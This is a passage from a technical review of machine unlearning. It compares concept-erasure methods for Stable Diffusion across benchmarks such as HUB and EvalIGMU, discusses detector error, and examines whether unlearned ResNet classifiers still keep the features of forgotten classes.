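There are also reasons to discount the positive results somewhat. The published figure for each combination of concept and method comes from whichever of two ways of choosing the layers worked better, and some of the counted pictures show only the target's texture or parts. The control shows that random interference does not revive a cat, but not that the edited model still contained the cat. The added values come from the original model, and Shi and colleagues accept that the edited model may be building the target from them.

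The evidence for residual knowledge is strongest for UCE and ESD-x. UCE leaves the drawing layers unchanged, $c'$ brings back nudity without any new pictures, and random sampling alone brings back objects after either method. The evidence is weaker for STEREO and task vectors and depends more on the probe.

### When hiding is enough

Defenders of suppression can reply that users see only a model's outputs, not its features. Someone using a generator on a company's website types prompts and receives images. They cannot insert an optimised vector, edit activations or supply a latent that another model has partly denoised, and the company chooses the sampler. For such a service, UCE's 4.4% is more relevant than its 71.2%. Avoidance may even be better, since it spares the unrelated objects that gradient ascent and STEREO damage, and the company can filter the model's outputs to catch what gets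 through.

The reply is good, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Typed words alone may get round the erasure, as with Ring-A-Bell's prompts. Many image services also let customers upload a picture and have part of it redrawn, which gives the model the kind of visual context used in inpainting tests. The reply also depends on the purpose being to stop the model from producing certain pictures, not to honour a deletion request.

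It fails altogether once a developer releases the weights. Anyone can then change the sampler, alter the activations, or use textual inversion to fit a vector to a folder of pictures and share it as a small file. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", the 2023 paper that introduced ESD, claims that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Yet textual inversion recovers the erased object in 65.9% of pictures after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u. Nobody would need these techniques with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the unedited model is public. The failure matters for a developer who erases a concept before a model's first release and relies on the erasure to stop people from generating it.

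## Third view: no single score can rank unlearning methods

A company that runs an image service and a developer who releases a model's weights face different risks, so they can reasonably choose different erasure methods. The third view extends this reasoning to every comparison of methods. A method that does well on some criteria does badly on others, so the best method depends on what the model is for. For example, a studio that wants its characters removed from an image generator may not mind if the model can no longer draw a banana, but a company that sells the generator to illustrators will mind a lot.

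Some comparisons could still hold for any purpose, because a method that beats another on every criterion is better whatever the user wants. The broadest evidence on how often this happens comes from Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), who ran seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two of the methods are ESD and UCE. The other five are:

- SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) leaves the weights alone. While the model generates an image, SLD steers the noise prediction away from the unwanted concept, much as a negative prompt does.
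- AC (concept ablation) fine-tunes the model to treat the target as some other concept, often a broader one.
- Selective Amnesia estimates how much each weight matters for what the model should keep, and discourages changes to the important ones while it trains the target away.
- Receler inserts small trainable modules after the cross-attention layers, uses a mask to limit where they act in the image, and trains them partly on adversarial prompts.
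- MACE combines a one-step edit of the cross-attention, similar to UCE's, with small fine-tuned updates. Its designers built it to erase many concepts at once.

### What HUB measures

HUB has 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Pikachu and Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). Moon and colleagues left out objects because they thought it unrealistic to remove anything as general as a car.

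Each target has 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote about 10,000 of them by listing attributes such as clothing and setting, then describing scenes that combine up to three of them, such as Pikachu in a knight's armour. Another 5,000 are translations of 1,000 prompts into five languages, and the last 1,000 are adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The papers that introduced the methods used between 1 and 50 prompts per concept, except for nudity, where they used the I2P set.

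The benchmark looks at each method from six perspectives:

- Faithfulness covers the target proportion, which is the share of images that still show the target, and the quality of the images.
- Alignment covers how well images match ordinary captions, and whether a prompt that names the target still produces everything else it mentions.
- Pinpoint-ness is the share of images that correctly show concepts related to the target, so a low score means over-erasure.
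- Multilingual robustness is the target proportion with translated prompts.
- Attack robustness is the target proportion with the Ring-A-Bell prompts.
- Efficiency covers time, memory and storage.

The table shows averages over the four categories. "Rest of prompt" is the share of a prompt's other objects that appear in the image. The average rank also includes two scores not shown in the table, one for how the images look and one for how well they match ordinary captions.

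| HUB (Moon and colleagues) | Target proportion | Related concepts kept | Rest of prompt | FID | Translated prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Minutes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.649 | 0.592 | 0.564 | 13.2 | 0.489 | 0.491 | | |
| UCE | 0.250 | 0.535 | 0.577 | 13.8 | 0.116 | 0.252 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Receler | 0.086 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 15.2 | 0.028 | 0.107 | 100 | 3.3 |
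| SLD | 0.228 | 0.502 | 0.569 | 16.6 | 0.086 | 0.196 | 0 | 3.7 |
| AC | 0.301 | 0.528 | 0.601 | 14.2 | 0.198 | 0.280 | 37 | 3.7 |
| ESD | 0.143 | 0.260 | 0.548 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.148 | 106 | 4.0 |
| MACE | 0.148 | 0.306 | 0.566 | 15.3 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 140 | 4.9 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.508 | 32.6 | 0.080 | 0.166 | 29,980 | 5.7 |

Neither Receler nor UCE is better for every purpose. Receler removes the most of the target concept, cutting its proportion from 0.649 to 0.086, but it nearly halves the retention of related concepts, from 0.592 to 0.316. UCE keeps related concepts almost intact and has the best average rank, but it ranks sixth of seven on removal and leaves the target in a quarter of the images.

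But the table is enough to rank some pairs of methods. ESD beats Selective Amnesia on all nine averages in the ranking and takes about 1/280 of the time, so these results give no reason to choose Selective Amnesia over ESD. UCE beats AC on eight of the nine averages and loses only on the one for the rest of the prompt.

The categories differ more than the averages suggest.

| Target proportion (Moon and colleagues) | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content |
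|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.628 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.647 |
| SLD | 0.012 | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.339 |
| AC | 0.022 | 0.413 | 0.330 | 0.438 |
| ESD | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.343 |
| UCE | 0.001 | 0.363 | 0.034 | 0.603 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.327 |
| Receler | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.272 |
| MACE | 0.002 | 0.196 | 0.050 | 0.344 |

UCE removes celebrities almost perfectly but has almost no effect on unsafe content. It changes the effect of particular phrases, which works for a name, but many different words can produce violence or nudity. For celebrities, UCE beats Receler on all nine scores, including the retention of related concepts, so someone who only wants to remove famous faces can choose between the two without weighing one criterion against another. The third view is right that the use has to be decided first, but the choice of method may then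 be easy.

Results also vary with the language of the prompt. After unlearning with AC, celebrities still appear in 2.2% of images for English prompts and 12.8% for translated ones. The Ring-A-Bell scores are less informative because, except for unsafe content, the adversarial prompts produce the target in the unedited model less often than plain requests do. Resisting them is therefore weak evidence of unlearning. These prompts also could not reveal the sort of residual knowledge that Lu and colleagues recovered with textual inversion.

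### Pikachu and the banana

To measure over-erasure, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to each target in CLIP's text space and generated ten pictures for each word. For Pikachu, these words include other cartoon characters and yellow things such as bananas. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana in 8 of 10 pictures. After Pikachu was removed, the count fell to 6 with UCE, 5 with SLD, 4 each with AC and MACE, 2 each with ESD and Selective Amnesia, and 1 with Receler. In one example, the model edited with MACE drew a banana in the wrong colour.

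With only ten pictures, a fall from 8 to 5 could easily be chance. A fall from 8 to 1 is hard to explain by chance, and after unlearning with Receler, lemons also fell from 9 to 1 and yellow birds from 10 to 1. Moon and colleagues conclude that unlearning affects whatever lies near the target in CLIP's space, including things that share only its colour or shape. They picked the examples in this case study by hand, but the averages over all the words show the same weakness.

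The three methods that leave the most of the target (AC, UCE and SLD) also keep related concepts best, which suggests that more thorough removal brings more over-erasure. Among the other four, however, Receler removes the most of the target and also keeps the most of the related concepts. This gives some support to the first view, because it means a better method can improve on both counts at once, at least compared with poor ones.

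### Unsafe content and the I2P prompts

Even Receler, the best method for removing unsafe content, leaves it in 27.2% of images, perhaps partly because the category is so broad. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that "violence" includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look quite different, and that some methods suppress only the most obvious kind.

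One method represents a broad concept with 16 "prototypes" instead of a single direction. To find them, it generates pairs of images with and without the concept, takes the difference between the two CLIP vectors in each pair, and clusters these differences. When a prompt is close enough to a prototype, the method uses that prototype as a negative prompt.

On the I2P prompts, this method reduced the share of inappropriate images from 35.6% to 5.2%. An overall score like this can hide large differences between categories, as the figures that Cai and colleagues reproduce for older methods show. ESD did better than RECE on violence, leaving 6.3% compared with 14.2%, but worse on sexual content, leaving 16.4% compared with 8.6%.

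I2P itself is a questionable benchmark for nudity. Moon and colleagues cite the dataset's own statistics, in which NudeNet assigns only 2.8% of the images a nudity probability above 50%. If the same share applies to prompts, only about 130 of the 4,703 prompts produce nudity. An unedited model would then avoid nudity on about 97% of the prompts, so a percentage over the whole set would make any unlearning method look more effective than it is.

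Papers usually report the total number of exposed body parts instead, which comes from the same small group of prompts. The baseline also varies between papers. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 exposed parts for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Gong and colleagues counted 646. A fall from 646 to 66 is still large, but a difference of 20 or 30 between two good methods may come from a handful of images.

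The choice of prompts can also change how the methods rank. Q16, a CLIP-based classifier of inappropriate images, flags 33.9% of the images the unedited model generates from I2P prompts and 64.7% of those it generates from HUB's unsafe prompts. SLD has the lowest rate on I2P, at 16.0%, but Receler and Selective Amnesia have lower rates than SLD on HUB's prompts. I2P is still useful because real users wrote its prompts and many do not ask for anything explicit. It is better suited to measuring how often a model produces unsafe images that nobody requested than to measuring how the model responds to deliberate requests.

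### How far to trust the detectors

The detectors introduce a further error. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2025) tested NudeNet and Q16 on 4,000 generated images of nudity and 4,000 matching images without it. NudeNet was almost always right when it reported nudity (99.58% precision), but it missed about 43% of the nude images (56.86% recall). Published nudity counts are therefore probably too low. The error may also differ between unlearning methods, if some leave vaguer nudity that the detector is more likely to miss.

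Q16 did far worse, with a recall of 5.78%. At the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured, it could not flag more than about 6% of any set of images, yet Cai and colleagues report that it flagged 54.5% of the unedited model's images for I2P's sexual prompts. Q16 must behave very differently with different settings or images. HUB uses Q16 for all its unsafe content, so HUB's figure of 0.272 for Receler is a poor estimate of how often the model produces something unsafe, though it can serve as a rough guide for comparing methods.

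For characters and styles, HUB relies on a vision-language model. It sees three images from the unedited model as references, compares the new image with them feature by feature, and decides whether the target is there. Moon and colleagues give its accuracy as about 83%, but this is the true positive rate, the share of images with the target in which the detector finds it. The false positive rate is 1.5% for characters and 4.7% for styles. If $t$ and $f$ are these two rates and $q$ is the true proportion of images with the target, the measured proportion is

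$$p = tq + f(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

For characters, the correction raises AC's 0.330 to 0.39 and lowers Receler's 0.026 to 0.013. For styles, Receler's 0.038 is below the false positive rate, so it is consistent with complete removal. The correction doesn't change the order within a category if the detector makes the same errors on every method's images, but Moon and colleagues did not check whether it does. They tested the detector on Disney characters, of which only Mickey Mouse is a HUB target, and on movements such as Impressionism rather than on individual artists.

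### What happens when ranks are averaged

UCE owes its first place to the way HUB adds things up. Three of the nine rankings concern removal of the target, five concern what the model keeps, and one concerns computing time. The average therefore gives preservation more than half of the weight. Suppose instead that a user averages the three removal ranks, then the five preservation ranks, and gives the two results equal weight:

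$$\text{Receler: } \frac{1.0 + 4.6}{2} = 2.8 \qquad \text{UCE: } \frac{5.7 + 1.2}{2} \approx 3.4$$

Receler now comes first. If computing time is added as a third part with equal weight, UCE leads again, by 3.0 to 3.2. None of these weightings is more correct than the others.

Ranks also hide the size of the differences. UCE ranks one place below SLD on preparation time because it needs six seconds and SLD needs none. Selective Amnesia also ranks one place below MACE, although it needs about 500 hours and MACE needs a little over two.

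A method's rank on even a single criterion can depend on how the scores are averaged. MACE has the best FID of the seven methods, 13.3, when each concept counts equally. It drops to fifth, with an FID of 15.3, when each category counts equally, because the three unsafe concepts, on which it does badly, then count as much as ten celebrities. A reader using HUB can look up the category and criteria that matter for their purpose and ignore the average rank.

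### EvalIGMU, eval-unlearn and UnlearnCanvas

Liu and colleagues' EvalIGMU framework instead divides the problem into five aspects: forgetting, preservation, image quality, robustness and efficiency. It covers only four targets (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes) but defines more carefully what the model should produce in their place. For "A naked girl playing on a beach", the model should draw a clothed girl on the same beach, and a black square or an unrelated landscape counts as a failure. For a red apple on a table, the model may draw an empty table or put another object on it.

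HUB's "rest of prompt" score addresses the same requirement by measuring whether the other objects are present. EvalIGMU mainly compares the erased model's images with those the original model generates when the prompt leaves out the target. Liu and colleagues tested ten methods and found that the main weaknesses were in preservation and robustness.

To replace the unreliable detectors, they trained their own classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, using both real and generated pictures. It detected 98.98% of the generated nudity, but all the generated images in this test came from the original model. A half-erased figure from an unlearned model may look different from anything in the classifier's training data. Liu and colleagues blame this kind of mismatch for the older detectors' failures.

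In their tests on objects, the ImageNet ResNet-50 that most papers use recognised only 70% of generated parachutes and 76% of generated churches, so some parachutes may have gone unnoticed even when a method scored 100% unlearning accuracy. The CLIP score could not replace the classifier, because its values for images with and without the target overlapped too much to show whether the target was gone.

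*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) is a software library that runs twelve methods and nine scores through the same program, with a public leaderboard for nudity erasure. Researchers can add a method or a score without rewriting the rest. The library also includes more methods that intervene during generation and leave the weights unchanged. Shared code removes one source of disagreement, since papers often run the same baseline with different settings. But the library measures basic erasure on I2P, so it has that collection's problems too. Nearly everything runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *eval-unlearn* lists newer versions and additional concepts as future work.

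| | HUB | EvalIGMU | eval-unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 33 celebrities, styles, characters and unsafe concepts | Nudity, one style, two objects | Nudity on the leaderboard, others possible |
| Methods | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Over-erasure of related concepts | 100 words per target | No separate test | Scores for concepts the user chooses |
| Attacks | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D |

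The older UnlearnCanvas, a collection of stylised images from 2024, tests the removal of styles and objects. According to Moon and colleagues, it measures removal, image quality, resistance to attack and efficiency, but not over-erasure of related concepts as HUB defines it. The benchmarks share few targets and use different attacks, so a method's rank in one is weak evidence of its rank in another. The methods listed by HUB and eval-unlearn do not include SalUn or MUNBa, the strongest methods in Wu and Harandi's tests on Stable Diffusion.

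### Preserving neighbouring concepts

Newer work has concentrated on over-erasure. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" and then checked how well the model drew things that look like guns or appear in similar scenes. The unedited model drew cameras correctly 92.54% of the time, compared with 39.68% after Co-Erasing, a method that uses pictures of the target as well as its name. Apparently the method suppressed the shapes and poses in the gun pictures along with the guns.

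Their own method, TICoE, also uses pictures, but it combines many descriptions of the target and processes its images at several scales to separate the target from things that merely resemble it. TICoE kept cameras at 92.06%, while UCE, which uses only text, kept them at 87.30%. After UCE erased another fish, the tench, goldfish fell from 98.15% to 59.62%, compared with 96.30% for TICoE.

The usual measures of general quality missed most of this. On COCO captions, Co-Erasing and TICoE had the same CLIP score, 0.304. Co-Erasing's FID was somewhat worse, at 35.94 against 30.86, but neither measure showed that more than half of the cameras were lost, because few everyday captions mention anything that resembles a gun. An unchanged COCO score, such as MUNBa's FID of 15.92, is therefore good evidence that a method spares unrelated content but weak evidence that it spares the target's neighbours.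 TICoE's designers chose the neighbours in this test, so its near-perfect scores need confirmation on other words.

Dog breeds make a harder test because they resemble one another closely. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased ten breeds at once and measured how often a classifier recognised the remaining breeds. Their training-free method, NLCE, weakens the target's direction in the text representation, adds back some of what the target shares with its neighbours, and then blanks out the parts of the image where traces of the target remain.

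| Ten dog breeds erased (Shi and colleagues) | Erased breeds still recognised | Other breeds recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.40% | 1.52% | 3.00 |
| UCE | 3.60% | 10.24% | 18.51 |
| RECE | 2.00% | 19.52% | 32.56 |
| ESD-x | 24.80% | 35.57% | 48.30 |
| GLoCE | 78.00% | 78.33% | 34.35 |
| NLCE | 26.80% | 91.90% | 81.49 |

MACE removed the ten breeds and nearly every other breed. Its CLIP score also fell from 34.99 to 21.67, so the damage went beyond neighbouring concepts. GLoCE, which tries to confine erasure to the target's region of the image, did little harm but failed to remove most of the targets. With celebrities, though, GLoCE was about as good as NLCE. When the prompt named Elon Musk and another person, GLoCE removed Musk in all but 0.67% of cases and kept the other person in 95.33%.

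The last column of the table is an attempt at a single score. With $a_t$ for accuracy on the erased breeds and $a_r$ for accuracy on the rest, it is

$$H = \frac{2\,(1-a_t)\,a_r}{(1-a_t)+a_r}.$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so it exposes failures like MACE's better than an ordinary average would. But it can't show which of two reasonable compromises is better. A method that left 2% of the targets and kept 70% of the other breeds would score 81.7, almost the same as NLCE, which left 26.8% and kept 91.9%. Anyone with a legal duty to remove the ten breeds would prefer the first method, while an illustrator who draws dogs would prefer NLCE.

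### Newer generators

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison that includes a newer model. It covers the erasure of nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching and a transformer instead of a U-Net. The paper's own method, CeFlune, compares how each linear layer responds to the target's name and to an empty prompt, then retrains only the layers whose responses differ most in pattern.

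The table shows the share of images without the target when the prompts are ordinary, then the CLIP score on 200 COCO captions. These CLIP scores are lower than Wu and Harandi's because the CLIP version and the captions are different.

| Six concepts, average (Li and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 14.17% / 25.75 | 31.42% / 25.37 |
| UCE | 68.67% / 25.65 | 35.08% / 25.36 |
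| ESD | 86.00% / 24.99 | 95.83% / 21.36 |
| SalUn | 86.67% / 25.50 | 92.75% / 25.82 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.17% / 25.56 | 97.75% / 15.16 |
| SLD (strongest setting) | 91.75% / 24.40 | 93.42% / 24.75 |
| CeFlune | 96.83% / 24.57 | 96.83% / 24.83 |
| SAeUron | 100.00% / 14.07 | not tested |

SAeUron, which suppresses features that a sparse autoencoder associates with the target, has a perfect erasure rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because its images largely stop matching their prompts, with a CLIP score of 14.07. After it erased Van Gogh's style, a vision-language model detected none of the apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs that the pictures should have contained. The collapse was almost identical for all six concepts, possibly because the settings in this comparison did not suit the method.

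A method's side effects can depend on the generator. ConceptPrune, which removes individual weights linked to the target, barely affected the CLIP score on version 1.4 but reduced it from 25.37 to 15.16 on version 3. UCE erased almost nothing on version 3. Li and colleagues had to adapt several of the older methods to the new architecture themselves, so some of these failures may come from their adaptations. SalUn worked well on version 3, with 92.75% erased and no loss in CLIP score.

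The erasure rates on the two generators are not directly comparable. Prompts were kept only if Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the target in all five test images. They were not screened this way on Stable Diffusion 3, which omits the target in 31.42% of images even when unedited. For nudity, it omits the target in 52.5% of images, so a method could get more than half of the possible score without changing anything.

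CeFlune has the best balance of the methods in the table, but its averages also obscure some weak results. Erasing parachutes from version 1.4 cut its CLIP score to 19.58. After CeFlune erased Van Gogh's style, five other painters' styles were missing from 22.8% of the pictures that should have had them, compared with 37.0% for ESD, so CeFlune preserved neighbouring styles better by that measure. But ESD did better on CLIP score for the same styles, with 29.05 compared with 24.93 for CeFlune.

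CeFlune's erasure rate was 93.2% on FLUX, another flow-matching model, but only 74.6% on SDXL, a larger U-Net model in the Stable Diffusion family. This suggests that a method with nearly complete erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can still leave the target in about a quarter of the images SDXL generates from ordinary prompts. Cai and colleagues also tested their prototypes on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only with adversarial prompts, where they did as well as or better than the one rival tested.

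## Has a ResNet classifier forgotten if its features still separate the class?

A small ResNet is the best model for testing the first two views against each other because researchers can retrain it many times. On the first view, a classifier has forgotten a class when its outputs match those of the retrained reference. On the second view, matching outputs are not enough, because the features $h(x)$ may still separate the forgotten class even when the final layer $W$ no longer predicts it.

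Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a paper from the AISTATS conference, looked for such leftovers with two tests. The first is a linear probe. They freeze the unlearned model's features, discard $W$, and train a new linear classifier on the full training set, including the forgotten class with its correct labels. Then they measure how many test pictures of that class the new classifier recognises. The second test needs no training. It averages the features of each class into a centre $\mu_k$ and gives every picture the label of the nearest one:

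$$\hat y = \arg\min_k \|h(x) - \mu_k\|_2.$$

Both tests use labelled pictures of the forgotten class, so they measure how well someone who already has such pictures could recover it.

Each number in the table is an average over the ten choices of forgotten class. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. UNSIR trains the model on noise designed to damage its performance on the class, then repairs the model. The SVD method removes directions in the features that are specific to the class.

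| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, one class forgotten (Gao and colleagues) | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Linear probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.98 | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Retrained reference | 94.74 | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| SalUn | 93.19 | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| Random labelling | 92.93 | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.26 | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 |
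| UNSIR | 91.84 | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 92.02 | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

SalUn's forget accuracy is 0%, but the probe recognises 92.57% of the class's pictures, almost as many as in the original model. When random labelling was used to remove the airplane class, forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the scores on both feature tests hardly changed throughout the run. *DECAF* (2026) also reports that the features of a forgotten class often stay in a tight cluster after the model begins to mislabel that class's pictures.

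### Why changing the last layer is enough

Neural collapse explains how a network can stop predicting a class while its features still separate that class. When a network trains until it makes almost no errors on its training data, each class's features cluster around a centre. The centres spread out at equal angles, as far from one another as possible, and each class's row of weights in $W$ points towards that class's centre.

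With three classes, the centres are vectors 120 degrees apart: $\mu_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mu_2 = (-0.5, 0.866)$ and $\mu_3 = (-0.5, -0.866)$. Suppose the rows of $W$ equal these centres. A picture of class 1 then scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. To forget class 1, we replace its row with $-0.5\mu_1$ and add $0.2\mu_1$ to the other two rows, which leaves the features unchanged. The same picture now scores −0.5 for class 1 and −0.3 for the other two, so the classifier no longer picks class 1 for it. A picture of class 2 scores 0.25, 0.9 and −0.6, and keeps its correct label.

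Gao and colleagues prove that NegGrad's objective leads to weights of this form, with $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_{\text{forget}} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\text{forget}}, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_{\text{forget}}.$$

The proof assumes that the features stay fixed. It shows that changing the last layer alone can be enough to make the classifier appear to forget a class, but it does not cover methods that can change every layer. The paper's measurements partly address that case. In models unlearned with such methods, the last-layer weights for the forgotten class had turned away from the centre of that class's features, while the weights for the retained classes were still well aligned with their own centres.

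They then ran the same methods with all but the last layer frozen. On CIFAR-10, SalUn again reached 0% forget accuracy, and its retain accuracy was 93.38%, slightly better than when it could change the whole network. Fine-tuning improved, with forget accuracy falling from 47.67% to 0%. On CIFAR-100, every restricted method except SVD left at most 5% forget accuracy. SVD had also failed at removing several classes when it could change the whole network.

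These models have the same features as the original, so a probe would detect the class as easily as before unlearning. The second view is right that forget and retain accuracy cannot distinguish these models from ones whose features have changed.

### What the probe finds in a model that never saw the class

The retrained reference also does well under the probe, at 77.35%. It was never trained on pictures of the forgotten class, so this accuracy can't come from remembering them. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 85.20%, above the original model's 75.00%. Features learned from some classes help to separate others. A network that has learned to tell dogs, deer and horses apart already has many of the features needed to recognize cats, and training the probe supplies the missing labels.

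A high probe score therefore doesn't prove residual knowledge. What counts is the excess over the reference:

$$\text{excess} = \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\text{retrained}).$$

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) applies this rule to models that several parties train jointly and counts only a positive excess as residual information about the class.

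By this measure, the methods in the table fall into two groups. SalUn scores 15.2 points above the reference and the original model scores 16.7 points above it, so SalUn has kept about 91% of the difference. Random labelling has kept about as much. With SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD, the probe still finds the class in more than 60% of its pictures, but that is below the reference, so not all of these models merely hide the class.

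The result also depends on how many classes the model must forget. The next table compares SalUn with the reference in all six settings that Gao and colleagues tried.

| Classes forgotten (Gao and colleagues) | Probe: original | Probe: retrained | Probe: SalUn | Excess | Excess, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.57 | +15.2 | +46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.00 | 67.33 | 89.63 | +22.3 | +31.4 |
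| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 77.80 | −7.4 | +15.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.90 | 60.94 | 72.66 | +11.7 | +20.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.80 | 46.40 | 55.60 | +9.2 | −2.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.08 | 30.36 | 56.52 | +26.2 | −4.6 |

On each dataset, the probe's excess accuracy over the reference grows with the number of forgotten classes. Probe accuracy hardly changes for the unlearned model but falls for the reference, presumably because the reference has fewer related classes to learn useful features from. The last row is these experiments' best evidence for the second view. The probe reaches only 30.36% accuracy on a model that never saw the 20 classes, but between 54% and 62% for all five methods that had brought forget accuracy below 10%.

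The nearest-centre test and the probe disagree on Tiny ImageNet. The nearest-centre test requires a class's features to form a compact group around their average, whereas the probe only requires a flat boundary between them and the rest. SalUn may have broken up the groups but left the classes separable. Anyone who reports one of these tests should also report the other.

The single-class result on CIFAR-100 also calls for caution because it rests on five classes, across which the original model's probe score has a standard deviation of nearly 12 points. The score measures only how often the probe correctly labels images of the forgotten class, so a probe that predicts that class too often can still score well. This may have happened with the retrained model, where accuracy on the retained classes falls from 76.01% at the output to 74.09% under the probe.

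Comparison with a reference model sometimes can't show whether unlearning worked. Gao and colleagues repeated the tests with a vision transformer (another kind of image network) pre-trained on ImageNet. Their reference was the same pre-trained network, fine-tuned without the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10 it scored 97.71% under the probe, against 98.17% for the original model. No unlearning method could score appreciably above that reference, because the knowledge probably came from ImageNet.

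### A final layer made of class centres

Gao and colleagues keep unlearning methods from training the last layer directly, so a method can lower forget accuracy only by changing the features. In their class-mean-features (CMF) classifier, each row of the last layer's weight matrix $W$ is the mean feature vector of its class, minus the average of all the class means, scaled to length one. They recompute these rows at the start of each epoch and freeze them while the unlearning method trains the other layers.

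Forgetting is much harder with the CMF classifier. SalUn's forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 0% to 78.07%, and its probe score falls only from 92.57% to 84.68%. SalUn with CMF therefore fails to forget at the output, and its probe score is still above the reference. UNSIR does far better, with a forget accuracy of 12.91% and a probe score of 31.16%, at a retain accuracy of 91.79%.

Gao and colleagues claim that methods with the CMF classifier consistently hold less information about the forgotten class than the retrained model. Their figures contradict this for SalUn and random labelling on CIFAR-10, and for every method except UNSIR on Tiny ImageNet with 20 classes forgotten.

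Whether a score below the reference is desirable depends on the purpose. UNSIR's 31.16% is 46 points below the score of a model that never trained on the class, so UNSIR must have damaged or rearranged features that the model would have learned from the other classes anyway. That may be useful if the goal is to make a class hard to relearn. It goes further than a deletion request requires, because a person has no legal claim on what a model learned from other people's pictures.

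### ImageNet with 100 to 300 classes removed

Forgetting one class of ten is a small test. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) used a larger one, removing 100, 200 or 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50 and comparing the resulting features with those of a retrained model. Retraining took 4,667 minutes, a little over three days.

Their first measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models on the same pictures. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' feature vectors for those pictures, with the average subtracted, and let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Then, in its linear form,

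$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ measures how similar the first model's features are for images $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ does the same for the second model. CKA is close to 1 when the same pairs of images have similar features in both models, even if the two models use different coordinates.

Every method that Kim and colleagues tested produced a model closer to the original than to the retrained one. When they applied the methods to the last layer alone, many produced features and accuracies similar to those of full unlearning, which agrees with the results on CIFAR. Their explanation is that adjusting the final layer is the easiest way to satisfy a loss that depends only on outputs.

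The finding is less damning than it sounds. The original model and the one retrained without 100 random classes already have a CKA of about 0.88, because many related classes remain. An unlearned model also starts from the original's weights, so it would stay closer to the original than to the retrained model unless it changed a great deal. The tables' score for the retrained model comes from comparing it with itself, so they don't show how similar two separate retraining runs would be.

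Kim and colleagues recognised the first of these problems and designed a harder task. They removed the 100 ImageNet classes that most resemble another image dataset, such as CUB, which covers 200 bird species. The retrained model then loses most of what would have helped it with birds. As a second measure, they tested how well the features transfer, using a simple classifier that labels each bird by a majority vote among the five labelled birds with the most similar features. Office-Home, in the last column, has 65 classes of objects.

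| Nearest-neighbour accuracy (Kim and colleagues) | Birds, 100 random classes removed | Birds, 100 closest classes removed | Office-Home, 100 closest classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4 | 43.4 | 80.3 |
| Retrained reference | 36.9 | 23.9 | 66.1 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 43.3 | 37.3 | 76.2 |
| DUCK | 39.0 | 33.6 | 73.6 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 33.9 | 13.7 | 53.3 |
| SalUn | 8.0 | 3.7 | 25.5 |

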